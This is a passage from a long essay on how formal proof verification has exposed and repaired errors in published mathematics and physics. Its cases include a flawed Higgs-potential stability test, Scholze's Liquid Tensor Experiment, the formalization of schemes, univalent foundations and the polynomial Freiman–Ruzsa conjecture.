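This test ensures that V has a lower bound in each direction, because the K₀² term dominates when K₀ is large. But stability requires a single lower bound for all directions, and the separate bounds could decrease without limit. This can't happen if J₄ is positive everywhere in the ball, since J₄ then stays above some fixed positive number. The problem arises when J₂ and J₄ reach zero together.

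#### The counterexample

Tooby-Smith's counterexample is the potential

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

where Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the two doublets and Im takes its imaginary part. For this potential, J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². So J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. The direction has to stay inside the ball, so k₂ is then 0, and J₂ is 0 too. Every direction passes the test.

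Now consider the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for small angles θ. For a fixed direction with k₂ below zero, V is a quadratic in K₀, and its lowest value is

−k₂² / (4(1 − k₁)²)

At θ = 90° this is −0.25. At 10° it is about −33, at 1° it is about −3,283, and it falls without limit as θ shrinks, so the potential is unstable. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean both that the potential is unstable and that it satisfies condition C. He comments that many readers would naively take it to be stable.

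#### What replaced it, and what depended on it

The corrected criterion puts the common floor back. A potential is stable exactly when there is one number c ≥ 0 such that, for every direction k,

J₄(k) ≥ 0, and if J₂(k) < 0 then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c · J₄(k).

When J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V in the direction k is −J₂²/(4J₄), so the second condition means that this value never goes below −c. The criterion is less convenient than condition C because it requires finding a single c that works for every k. Tooby-Smith leaves open whether a simpler correct criterion exists.

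The Lean proof shows that condition C is necessary for stability but not sufficient. This refutes the main theorem of the 2006 paper, which is a reworking of condition C, although Tooby-Smith did not formalize the reworking, which he considers easy to follow in the original. He does not expect the error to have much effect on later work. It concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the fourth-degree terms, for which the paper's conclusions hold. But the standard reference was wrong about some potentials for twenty years, and Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had noticed.

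As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. The paper was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone tried to formalize, so he concludes that there may be many more such errors. We can't estimate the error rate from one paper, but the result is more worrying because he chose a paper he expected to be right.

### How often does this happen?

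People who formalize mathematics say they find mistakes all the time. Rodriguez Caballero used Isabelle to find a gap in a one-page note on Pythagorean triples, and asked the Isabelle mailing list for similar cases. Paulson, Manuel Eberl and colleagues replied. Eberl wrote that it is "at most a slight exaggeration" to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. He had found many himself in the previous few years.

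Eberl added that most of these mistakes are easy to fix, that people often say they are not really mistakes, and that hardly anyone publishes them. Even when a mistake is less trivial, he estimates that the original authors answer a polite email only about half the time. He also described a proof that could not easily be repaired and was eventually replaced by a much more complicated proof of a stronger statement.

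This is one experienced person's impression, and there doesn't seem to be a systematic count to compare it with. A proper count would take a list of formalizations chosen in advance and record any errors each one revealed. Browning and colleagues have come closest so far. They found slips in nine of 50 *Annals* papers, but they formalized only the statements of the main theorems. Checking the proofs as well would presumably reveal more.

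Published cases are a poor substitute. Formalizers write up the interesting errors but rarely the trivial gaps, so published cases make errors look rarer than they are and the typical error look more serious than it is. Eberl's remark is consistent with both biases.

Bernstein's list, which runs to October 2026, covers errors in published proofs however people found them. One recent entry lists Axiom's counterexamples to more than 30 published claims related to the classification of finite simple groups. Bernstein does not say whether formalization exposed these errors. AI agents completed the formal proof of the classification in the same year, so a very large theorem can hold even when dozens of published claims related to it are false. Whether we record a confirmation or a set of refutations depends on whether we count the classification or the individual claims.

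### Are most of the errors harmless?

On the evidence so far, most errors found by formalization do not affect the main theorem. Roby's and Shchur's results both still hold, as does the Kepler conjecture after hundreds of small corrections to its proof. Bergman's reviews also support this, though less strongly.

A 2014 message to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, *formal proofs /query*, uses a much stricter standard. The writer asked whether mathematicians had ever accepted a theorem, begun to formalize it, and then found an error so bad that the problem was wide open again for a substantial time. The writer thought people would probably have heard about it if this had happened. None of the three cases here meets that standard. The Higgs theorem comes closest, but its replacement appeared in the same paper as the counterexample.

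I would not conclude that errors of this kind can safely be ignored.

People can judge an error harmless only once somebody has found another proof. Nobody knew whether the sharp bound was true until Gouëzel and Shchur found their new proof.

The harm an error does also depends on how people use the theorem. A false claim about a rare special case may never matter in pure mathematics, but in cryptography attackers look for such cases. Bernstein's list includes a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption scheme that became an ISO standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the scheme. Alignment theory may be closer to cryptography in this respect, because its theorems are meant to hold for capable systems that search widely for ways to reach their goals.

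### What the three papers had in common

In all three papers, the faulty step looks very much like a correct one, and it is the sort of step that an expert reads quickly. Bernstein quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Roby misquoted his own theorem, and the Higgs paper treated a separate floor for each direction as a common floor. Heavy calculation does not explain the errors. Shchur's proof has plenty of it, but a first-year student could check the step that failed, which compares a sum with an area.

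The errors probably also went unnoticed partly because few people read the proofs closely. People cited all three papers for their results, and one can use a bound or a stability test without reading its proof. The errors lasted about 59, 6 and 20 years. Nobody knows how many people read the proofs in that time, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Having many readers does not always expose a gap, either. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a June 2026 *Fortune* story, reports that Axiom's verification system flagged a gap in a famous 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap, and they replied that Aumann surely knew. Readers who trust an author will fill a gap like this without noticing,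 but a proof assistant does not accept the proof until somebody supplies the missing step.

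## When did formalization change the definitions and the proof?

Unlike Roby, Shchur and the physicists behind the Higgs theorem, who were unaware of the errors in their papers, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn suspected that one of his proofs might contain an error. On 5 December 2020 he published *Liquid tensor experiment*, a challenge to formalize a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen. The project that followed is a good test of what formalization can do for a new theory, because the theorem was recent, Scholze had doubts about it, and almost nobody had read the proof.

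### The theorem and the doubts

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing continuity, with objects called condensed sets. Topological spaces combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can have their usual notion of closeness, or one in which every number is isolated from all the others. Mapping the isolated version to the usual one pairs every number with itself, with none left over, so an algebraist would expect the two versions to be the same, but they are different spaces. A condensed set records all the ways to map profinite sets, which are like infinitely fine dust, into a space. This makes the difference between the two versions of the real numbers an object that mathematicians can calculate with.

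Decimal expansions show how a continuous line can be built from a profinite set, in which no two points are connected. The infinite sequences of digits after the decimal point form such a set. Gluing together sequences that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, turns it into the interval from 0 to 1.

The theorem is about whether this approach works for functional analysis over the real numbers, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of functions. Its statement is

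Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1

where 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1. Here S is any profinite set, and M_p′(S) is a space of measures on S, which are ways of spreading positive and negative weight over it. V is a p-Banach space, in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|^p. The group Ext¹ counts the non-obvious ways of combining V and M_p′(S) into a larger object, and the higher groups measure more elaborate versions of the same thing. If they all vanish, mathematicians can treat much of functional analysis as algebra. Scholze wrote that the hope of applying condensed sets to real functional analysis "stands or falls" with the theorem.

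He had several reasons to doubt the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he worked it out in his head during one week in July 2019. He finished on the Friday despite a hangover, because he feared he could not rebuild it all on Monday. He wrote it down that November. A year later he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and every study group he knew of had stopped short of this proof. The proof's central statement repeats "for every … there is …" three times, and the constants have to be chosen in exactly the right order.

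People would also use the theorem as a black box, so they might never notice a mistake. Scholze recalled once having a proof of another conjecture that convinced some top mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal mistake. For a theorem this important, he wrote, "being 99.9% sure is not enough". Buzzard was equally sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that proof had been through 30 years of scrutiny.

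### From challenge to completion

Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the project. He started with Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes, because Scholze told him that this technical result was his main worry. A complex is a chain of groups and maps in which applying two maps in a row always gives zero. It is exact if everything that a map sends to zero is an output of the previous map. The theorem is about complexes that are approximately exact. For every m, there are numbers k and c₀ such that, when another parameter exceeds c₀, certain complexes are exact up to stage m with a loss of precision bounded by k.

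Commelin needed a month just to state the theorem in Lean. About fifteen people then joined in, each choosing lemmas close to their own specialty, while Scholze answered questions in the project's chat. They finished formalizing Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021. Deriving the main theorem from it took until 14 July 2022, because Lean's library lacked much of the necessary algebra. In a chat thread titled *blogpost* (2022), Ben Toner reported that the project contained 90,967 lines and 3,400 lemmas.

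Commelin's slides *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023) quote Scholze on the two halves of the formalization. During the first half, Scholze saw the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips, which "really radically changed" his confidence in the argument. The second half did not raise his confidence, which he said was already at 100%.

### Two repairs

Scholze's verdict on the written proof was that it was correct, apart from "some usual slight imprecisions". Two of them had worried him.

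One concerned quotient norms. A quotient groups vectors into classes, with two vectors in the same class when their difference lies in a chosen subspace. The size, or norm, of a class is the infimum of its members' sizes, which is the largest number that none of them falls below. There may be no member of exactly that size. For example, if the members have sizes 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, the infimum is 1, but no member has size 1. An argument that relies on picking the smallest member therefore fails. Instead, we have to pick one that is slightly too large and carry the excess through every later estimate, so the Lean version proves its bounds up to an arbitrarily small error.

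Scholze said he was "sweating a little bit" one day over this oversight. Fixing it took only very minor changes, but he said it was precisely the kind of mistake that had made him ask for a formalization.

The other problem, an error in the third hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, was also quick to fix. But Scholze had reason to worry, because his argument left so little room for error that it might have failed if one step had needed constants very different from those he had claimed.

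### A simpler complex

The largest change to the proof came from an attempt to avoid work. To calculate Ext groups for a group A, mathematicians replace A with a chain of simpler groups. The first is Z[A], which consists of formal sums of symbols [a], one for each element a of A. In Z[A] the sum [a] + [b] is different from [a + b], so to get back to A one has to impose the relation

[a + b] − [a] − [b] = 0

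for every a and b. The second group has a symbol for each pair (a, b), and so for each of these relations. There are then relations between the relations, which need a third group, and so on without end. Breen and Deligne's theorem guarantees a chain of this kind that works uniformly for every A. Its proof relies on homotopy theory, a branch of topology that nobody had formalized in the form required, and it does not produce an explicit chain.

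The team therefore postponed the problem. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof or construction. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe how the team used it. They would name an object, list the properties it should have, and let everyone build on those properties before anyone had constructed the object. For the Breen–Deligne chain, which we can call C(A), the list had two entries, as the Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, explains:

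1. C(A) depends on A in a uniform way, so that a map from A to B gives a map from C(A) to C(B).
2. C(A ⊕ A) is equivalent to two copies of C(A), in a standard sense called homotopy.

The original chain also has a third property. It is a resolution of A, which means that it is exact and encodes A completely. The proof of Theorem 9.4 never used this. Once the list was that short, Commelin realized that a much simpler chain would do:

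… → Z[A⁸] → Z[A⁴] → Z[A²] → Z[A]

The exponent doubles at each stage, and explicit formulas give all the maps. Commelin's *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* says that the team first wrote down the properties and then discovered an easier object that behaved similarly.

Topologists already knew this chain as Mac Lane's Q′ construction. But Q′(A) is not a resolution of A, so the team needed to show that if Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) is zero for every i ≥ 0, then so is Extⁱ(A, B). As far as they knew, this lemma did not appear in the literature, so it counts as a modest new result. With it, the whole proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory.

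Anyone could have drawn up the same list on paper, but there was little reason to, because citing a stronger theorem than necessary takes no extra work in an ordinary paper. In Lean in 2021, using the stronger theorem would have meant formalizing a large piece of topology first, so it was worth finding out exactly what the proof used.

As a second new result, the team worked out explicit values for the numbers k and c₀ in Theorem 9.4, which guarantees only that suitable numbers exist. This answered Question 9.9 in Scholze's lecture notes.

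### Why the proof works

When Scholze issued the challenge, he did not understand why his argument worked. To prove a theorem about real vector spaces, he had to work with series in a variable T with integer coefficients instead of the real numbers. He asked in the challenge whether someone could find a proof that stayed within the real numbers.

The difficulty with the real numbers appears even with two weights. In M_p′(S), the size of a pair of weights (x, y) is |x|^p′ + |y|^p′. If p′ = 1/2, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their midpoint, (½, ½), has size √½ + √½, or about 1.41. The points of size at most 1 therefore do not form a convex set, so many standard tools of geometry no longer apply.

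Now write a real number as a series a₀ + a₁T + a₂T² + …, with T standing for ½, much as one writes it in binary. The size of the series is

|a₀| + |a₁|r + |a₂|r² + …, where r = (½)^p′

The power p′ now applies only to the fixed number r. The coefficients are not raised to any power, so the problem is convex again.

Scholze saw this because of a lemma he would normally have skipped. The proof uses Gordan's lemma, a well-known result about whole-number points in a cone, and Bhavik Mehta spent a week proving it in Lean. Commelin reports that the convex geometry this required made Scholze realize that the key step replaces a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about whole numbers.

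This gain in understanding is real but limited. When asked who besides the authors now understood the proof, Scholze named the computer and Commelin. Commelin's own attempts to read the pen-and-paper version had "all failed dramatically", and he learned the argument by working through it in Lean, one goal at a time. Commelin and Topaz quote Scholze as calling the proof a thick jungle that Lean had helped to navigate. He had been essentially unable to keep all its objects in mind while looking for the proof, and he thought readers had the same problem. According to a later set of slides, also called *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, the question of why the proof passes through arithmetic has been only partly answered. The slides also include the question of whether there is a proof that does not need computer verification.

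### Checking a thousand definitions

The statement of Scholze's theorem in Lean depends on more than 1,000 definitions, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers. Scholze thought it infeasible to check all the definitions. If one of them made Ext always zero, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof.

The team responded by proving simple facts about each object in the statement, as the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains. For example, they proved that Lean's real numbers have the properties that single out the real numbers among all ordered fields. They also proved that Ext¹(Z/n, Z/n) is Z/n, where Z/n is the group of whole numbers modulo n, which rules out a definition that always gives zero. Commelin and Topaz compare this to recognizing a duck by how it looks, swims and quacks. The method gives strong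 evidence that the definitions are right, but not proof, and it works only if people already know how the objects should behave. For a theory with few worked examples, such as infra-Bayesianism, somebody would have to supply the examples first.

### Three definitions of a scheme

The Liquid Tensor Experiment changed the proof far more than the concepts. Formalizing schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, was mostly work on a definition. Buzzard began it in 2017 with two first-year undergraduates, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau. Mathematicians had used schemes since the 1960s without any trouble over the definition, but it took three attempts to get one into Mathlib. Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues (2021) describe the work in *Schemes in Lean*.

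We build a simple scheme from a ring R by treating its elements as functions on a space. For each element f, D(f) is the region where f is not zero. We can divide by f there, so the functions on D(f) form a new ring, R[1/f], of fractions whose denominators are powers of f. Forming this ring is called localization. We get all other schemes by gluing such spaces together.

#### The first attempt

The team initially defined R[1/f] as one particular set of fractions. But different elements can give the same region. For example, f = x² and g = −x³ are zero in exactly the same places. Textbooks say R[1/f] and R[1/g] are "canonically isomorphic" and use whichever is convenient. In Lean they are different rings, because their fractions have different denominators. Reid Barton suggested allowing division by every element that is nowhere zero on the region, so nobody has to choose between f and g.

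They had more trouble proving that their simple schemes satisfied the definition of a scheme. They had proved a result about a chain of rings such as R[1/f][1/g], where one allows division by f and then by g, but they needed it for a chain such as R[1/fg]. A mathematician would call the two chains the same, but in Lean, one line from the Stacks Project, a large online reference work, became several hundred lines of code.

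The phrase "canonically isomorphic" had hidden a step that the proof needed. Each ring in one chain has to be matched with a ring in the other, and the matching has to respect the maps along the chains, so that crossing over and then moving along gives the same result as moving along and then crossing over. The matching did respect the maps, as everyone would have expected, but the published proof did not check this.

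Buzzard (2024), in *Grothendieck's use of equality*, finds the same habit throughout algebraic geometry, including in the work of Alexander Grothendieck, who introduced schemes. Buzzard calls the principle that canonically isomorphic objects may be treated as equal "meaningless", because nobody has defined "canonical". In every case he knows of, someone can fill in the missing steps, and he does not say that the literature is wrong. Roby's lost tensor product shows that the habit can do harm, though in that case the two objects were not isomorphic.

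Eckl (2026) replies in *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality* from the point of view of univalent foundations, in which a canonical isomorphism becomes a kind of equality. Univalent foundations would not have saved much work here, because one would still have to check that the maps agree, as Buzzard and colleagues point out.

#### The second and third attempts

Ramon Fernández Mir rewrote the definition for his master's project, using a new theory of localization by Amelia Livingston. Instead of fixing one ring as the localization, they used a test that any ring could pass. Neil Strickland supplied the test. Let S be the set of elements we want to divide by. A map f from R to a ring T makes T a localization of R at S if:

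- f sends every element of S to something that has an inverse in T;
- every element of T has the form f(r)/f(s), with r in R and s in S;
- f sends r to zero exactly when sr = 0 for some s in S.

Both R[1/f][1/g] and R[1/fg] satisfy Strickland's three conditions for division by fg, so a theorem about all rings that satisfy them applies to both. Using this general theorem removed hundreds of lines of code. The team expected to struggle to reprove the earlier result in this more general form, but it was easy because the proof in the Stacks Project had used only those three conditions.

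A scheme carries a sheaf, a rule that assigns functions to each region so that functions that agree on overlaps combine into a single function. The new definition relied on separate definitions for sheaves of sets, groups and rings, so the team kept having to prove the same results again. The third version, the version that went into Mathlib, used Scott Morrison's category theory library to define them all at once.

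All three versions describe the same schemes, so algebraic geometers lost no theorems and did not have to change what they say. Formalization changed which facts about localization come first. It is unclear how much the number of attempts shows, since Buzzard and colleagues attribute it mainly to being beginners.

### Maps without drawings

Gonthier's hypermaps, the sets of darts that he used to confirm the four colour theorem, changed a definition more visibly. A drawing makes it obvious that a map lies flat in the plane. A set of darts has no position, so "flat" needs a new meaning, and Gonthier's definition is a matter of counting. Following one of the three rules from dart to dart eventually leads back to the start, so each rule divides the darts into loops. There is one loop for each region, one for each meeting point and one for each border. A connected hypermap is planar when

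regions + meeting points + borders = darts + 2

A single triangle has two regions (the inside and the outside), three corners and three sides, for a total of 8. It has six darts, one for each corner of each region, and 6 + 2 is also 8. For a map on the surface of a doughnut whose regions have no holes, the two sides of the equation differ by 2.

This definition let Gonthier replace appeals to a picture, such as the claim that a closed loop separates its inside from its outside, with statements about finite sets. He still had to connect the result to ordinary regions of the plane, because the theorem is about those regions. Combinatorialists had studied hypermaps since the 1970s, and Gonthier used them in place of drawings, which a formal proof could not rely on.

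### Mathematics or software?

Any complete proof would need some of these changes. An infimum that no member attains is a problem on paper as well as in Lean, and so is a matching that might not respect the maps. A patient referee could have raised either problem.

Other changes exist only because of how a proof assistant works. Division is the standard example. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets x/0 equal to 0, a convention that reflects no new understanding of division. This causes no contradiction, because theorems that need a nonzero denominator list it as a condition. But it can mislead readers, because the equation 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0 in Lean and no solution in ordinary mathematics.

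The scheme project ran into a subtler example. If U is a region of a space and ι is the map that sends every point to itself, then ι(U) is obviously U. In Lean, however, this is a theorem rather than part of the definition, and substituting one for the other inside a larger expression produced errors. Barton found a way to avoid the substitution. The problem comes from Lean's dependent type theory, in which the type of one object can depend on another object. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) recalls Buzzard's claim that Isabelle's simpler type system was not up to the job. But *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (2021) describes a formalization of schemes in Isabelle that proves the same benchmark theorem as the first Lean version. Formalizing the same theory in different systems is probably the best way to tell whether a change reflects a discovery about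 the mathematics or an adjustment to the software.

Commelin's complex belongs partly on both sides. The reason to look for another proof was specific to Lean, whose library had no stable homotopy theory, but the simpler proof is valid everywhere. Gaps in a library may now put less pressure on teams to find such proofs. Agents that can write 13 million lines in 11 days might have formalized the homotopy theory, and the team would have had a complete proof without learning that it was more complicated than necessary.

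## When did it send a research programme in a new direction?

Scholze asked for a formal proof because he had doubts about one theorem, but Vladimir Voevodsky lost confidence, around 2000, in the way mathematicians check each other's work. He won a Fields Medal in 2002 for his work in algebraic geometry, but he largely turned away from that field to build new foundations for mathematics that a computer could use.

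### Voevodsky's two errors

Two errors worried Voevodsky, and people found both without software. He describes them in the slides of a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton (Voevodsky, 2014, *Univalent Foundations*).

One error was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, which adapts tools for studying shapes to the study of algebraic equations. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During these lectures, Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

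The other error took longer to settle. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem describing homotopy types (shapes considered up to stretching and squashing) in terms of algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but he could not say where the proof went wrong, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed he was right until the autumn of 2013. The IAS's *Publications* page for Voevodsky still says only that the error "probably" lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4.

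The magazine Nautilus puts this at two errors in about 60 papers. That is far below the rate in Bergman's reviews, although it counts only the errors that came to light. Voevodsky was more troubled by how long the errors had gone unnoticed. He was starting to work on higher-dimensional structures that were much harder to write down, and he asked who would catch his mistakes there if simpler mistakes took years to find. He looked for a practical proof assistant but found none. He blamed the foundations of mathematics. Logicians had designed them to show that mathematics could be made rigorous, and nobody had expected to use them for everyday work.

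### Treating equivalent things as equal

In set theory, the usual foundation, two sets are equal only if they have exactly the same members. Suppose one author labels the corners of a square 1, 2, 3, 4 and another labels them a, b, c, d. Every geometric fact about one square is true of the other, but in set theory they are different objects, so a proof about the first does not formally apply to the second. Mathematicians ignore the difference, and Buzzard's team had to write hundreds of extra lines because of this habit when they formalized schemes.

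Univalent foundations replace sets with types, and include an axiom about when two types are equal:

(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B)

The sign ≃ stands for an equivalence, a matching that can be undone. Under the axiom, the ways A and B can be equal correspond exactly to the ways they can be matched. So the two labelled squares are equal, and any theorem about one carries over to the other.

They are equal in eight ways, because there are eight ways to match the corners so that neighbours stay neighbours, one for each rotation or reflection of the square. Grayson (2022), in *Voevodsky's contribution to the foundation of mathematics*, remarks that symmetry therefore arises from the logic itself. Voevodsky pictured a type as a space, its members as points, and each equality as a path from one point to another. A set is then a type in which any two paths between the same points count as the same path.

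This picture came partly from the refuted paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky had tried to describe homotopy types using algebra. Voevodsky now reversed the idea, taking homotopy types as the basic objects and describing the rest of mathematics in terms of them. He worked on this from 2005 and first presented it publicly in Munich in November 2009. Others, including Martin Hofmann, Thomas Streicher, Steve Awodey and Michael Warren, had been working in the same direction since 1995. In 2012–13 the IAS ran a special year on the subject with about 25 members, according to its report *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013).

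It is debatable whether the new foundations did what Voevodsky wanted. He mainly wanted computers to check proofs, as SciLogs' *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* points out, and the foundations were a means to that end. None of the large formal proofs described so far needed univalence. In July 2022 Buzzard, in *Selling computers to mathematicians*, told univalent mathematicians that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had succeeded in Lean, which is not a univalent system, and that as far as he knew no other community had tried it. So the best case for univalent foundations is probably the mathematics that came out of them.

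### The Blakers–Massey theorem

The clearest example is a theorem that A. L. Blakers and William Massey published in the early 1950s. Suppose we build a space P by gluing X to Y along a shared part Q. A path in P from a point of X to a point of Y has to cross the glued part. Some paths cross once, and each point of Q gives such a path, but others may go back and forth many times. The theorem gives conditions under which we can ignore the paths that cross more than once.

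It relies on a measure called connectivity. A space is n-connected if it has no interesting features up to dimension n. For example, the surface of a ball is 1-connected, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point, but it is not 2-connected, because the surface itself surrounds a hole. A map is n-connected if, roughly, it preserves all such features up to dimension n. The theorem states that if the map from Q to X is m-connected and the map from Q to Y is n-connected, then the map

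Q → {paths in P from a point of X to a point of Y}

is (m+n)-connected. Up to dimension m+n, the direct crossings are all there is.

#### A new proof

Eric Finster, Dan Licata and Peter LeFanu Lumsdaine found a proof of the Blakers–Massey connectivity theorem in homotopy type theory, the branch of type theory that developed around Voevodsky's ideas. Kuen-Bang Hou (Favonia) formalized it in the proof assistant Agda. *A Mechanization of the Blakers–Massey Connectivity Theorem in Homotopy Type Theory* (Hou, Finster et al., 2016) describes two versions of about 700 lines each, not counting libraries.

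The proof fixes a starting point and assigns a type of "codes" to every path from it. A code is a way of obtaining the path from a direct crossing, ignoring everything above dimension m+n. The proof defines codes separately for paths ending in X and paths ending in Y, and the two definitions have to agree where X and Y meet. Univalence is needed here because it turns an equivalence between the two types of codes into the equality the construction requires. Finding this equivalence is the hardest part. The rest of the proof shows that every path has exactly one code.

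The theorem was sixty years old, so only the proof was new. Hou and colleagues call it "essentially new" and much more elementary than earlier proofs in similarly general settings. The proof doesn't use homology calculations or any particular way of modelling a space.

#### From type theory to ordinary mathematics

In January 2015 the homotopy theorist Charles Rezk used Hou's formalization to write an ordinary proof, which he described as "reverse engineered" from the one in type theory (Rezk, 2015, *Proof of the Blakers-Massey Theorem*). He wrote it for ordinary spaces, but expected it to work in any ∞-topos, a setting for homotopy theory of which ordinary spaces are one example. This translation proved no new theorem, but it gave homotopy theorists a version they could read without learning type theory.

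The blog post *A diagram of (thin and fat) pushouts in type theory* quotes the mathematician Urs Schreiber as saying that a newcomer to homotopy theory explained this proof to Rezk, who said he had tried and failed to find it by traditional means. This account is second-hand, but if accurate, it is good evidence that type theory made the proof easier to find.

#### A more general theorem

The new theorem came from Mathieu Anel, Georg Biedermann, Finster and André Joyal. They noticed that the proof uses very little about connectivity, so other properties could take its place. Anel, Biedermann and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Blakers-Massey Theorem*, replace the connected maps with any class L that belongs to a "modality". This means that every map splits into a part in L followed by a part in a complementary class, and that the splitting survives when one restricts attention to part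 of the target space. Write f and g for the maps from Q to X and Y. The new theorem is:

if Δf □ Δg is in L, then the map from Q to the space of paths is in L.

Here Δf records the pairs of points that f sends to the same place, and □ is a standard way of combining two maps. Taking L to be the n-connected maps for a suitable n gives back the original theorem.

Their companion paper, *Goodwillie's Calculus of Functors and Higher Topos Theory* (2017), uses a different L to prove a result in Goodwillie's calculus, a separate subject from the one Blakers and Massey were studying. Goodwillie's calculus approximates complicated constructions on spaces by simpler ones, much as polynomials approximate a curve. A map is a Pₙ-equivalence if the n-th approximation turns it into an equivalence. The result is that if f is a Pₘ-equivalence and g is a Pₙ-equivalence, then the map corresponding to the one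 above is a Pₘ₊ₙ₊₁-equivalence.

Type theory was only one source of the theorem. Wojciech Chachólski, Jérôme Scherer and Kay Werndli had recently found a similar generalization by quite different methods, and Anel and colleagues say that it inspired the statement of their own theorem. But their proof came from the line of work that included formalization in Agda. *An Elementary Approach to Truncations* (2018) adapts that proof to a setting without infinite constructions, which was possible because the proof hardly uses them.

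### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

The gap between proof and formalization was much shorter in combinatorics. On 9 November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao shared *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023), which proves Katalin Marton's polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR). Tao then started a project to formalize the proof. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), he announced on 5 December, 26 days after the paper appeared, that Lean had accepted it.

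The conjecture is about sets of strings of n bits, which we add bit by bit without carrying. Let A be such a set, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. Usually A + A is much larger than A. It is no larger if A is a subspace, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its members. PFR states that if A + A is only a little larger than A, then A is close to a subspace. More exactly, if A is nonempty and

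|A + A| ≤ K|A|,

then 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace H are enough to cover A, where H has at most as many members as A. For K = 2, that is 8,192 copies.

#### What Lean caught

Tao reported only "very minor typos" in the paper (Tao, 2023, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*), which he and his co-authors had already been through several times. The blueprint had more slips, sometimes omitting standard conditions or recording the wrong dependencies between lemmas, but these were easy to fix. The condition that Browning and colleagues found missing from the journal version is presumably that A is nonempty. Without it the theorem fails trivially, because every subspace contains the string of zeros and so can't be as small as the empty set.

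Tao had been less lucky a month earlier. While formalizing another of his recent papers, Tao (2023) discovered that the expression

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1))

is infinite when n = 3 and k = 2, because the denominator is zero. He could repair the argument by treating small n separately and changing some constants. As a check on correctness, then, the PFR project mostly gave a confirmation. Its effect on later work is more interesting.

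#### Changing the exponent

Jyun-Jie Liao reduced the exponent from 12 to 11 and then to 9, which lowers the number of copies for K = 2 from 8,192 to 1,024. Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture*, describes the changes as a few simple refinements of the original proof. That proof works with random variables instead of sets and uses their entropy, or uncertainty, to measure how far apart they are. An exponent of C′ in the entropy version gives an exponent of at most C′ + 1 in the version for sets. Liao's first refinement lowered C′ from 11 to 10.

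To test such a change, the team could edit their existing Lean proof, much as Gouëzel and Shchur had tightened their constant in Isabelle. The original proof fixed the value of a constant, η, in one of its definitions. The blueprint chapter *Improving the exponents* says to let η be any positive number and to add the old value as a condition in the one theorem that needs it. The team could then add the new lemmas.

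The project continued in this way as the theory grew. In April 2024, *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion*, by Gowers, Green and colleagues, extended PFR from strings of bits to a much larger family of groups. Within weeks Tao and Liao had agreed to formalize both this extension and the exponent 9 (Tao 2024, *New PFR papers*). The project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, now lists both among its six main theorems, all proved in Lean.

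Liao found the better exponents on paper, but one improvement came directly from the formalization. A corollary of PFR about functions that almost respect addition originally had a bound of 4K²². To make the Lean proof more manageable, the formalizers had split the proof of PFR into two halves, joined by an intermediate statement that was messier but more precise than the final theorem. In December 2023, Gouëzel (2023) derived the corollary from this intermediate statement in *hom_PFR*, which lowered the bound to K¹². For K = 2, that is 4,096 instead of almost 17 million. The new result is modest, and any reader of the paper could have found it, but nobody had a reason to isolate the intermediate statement until the proof had to be split.

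### The Equational Theories Project

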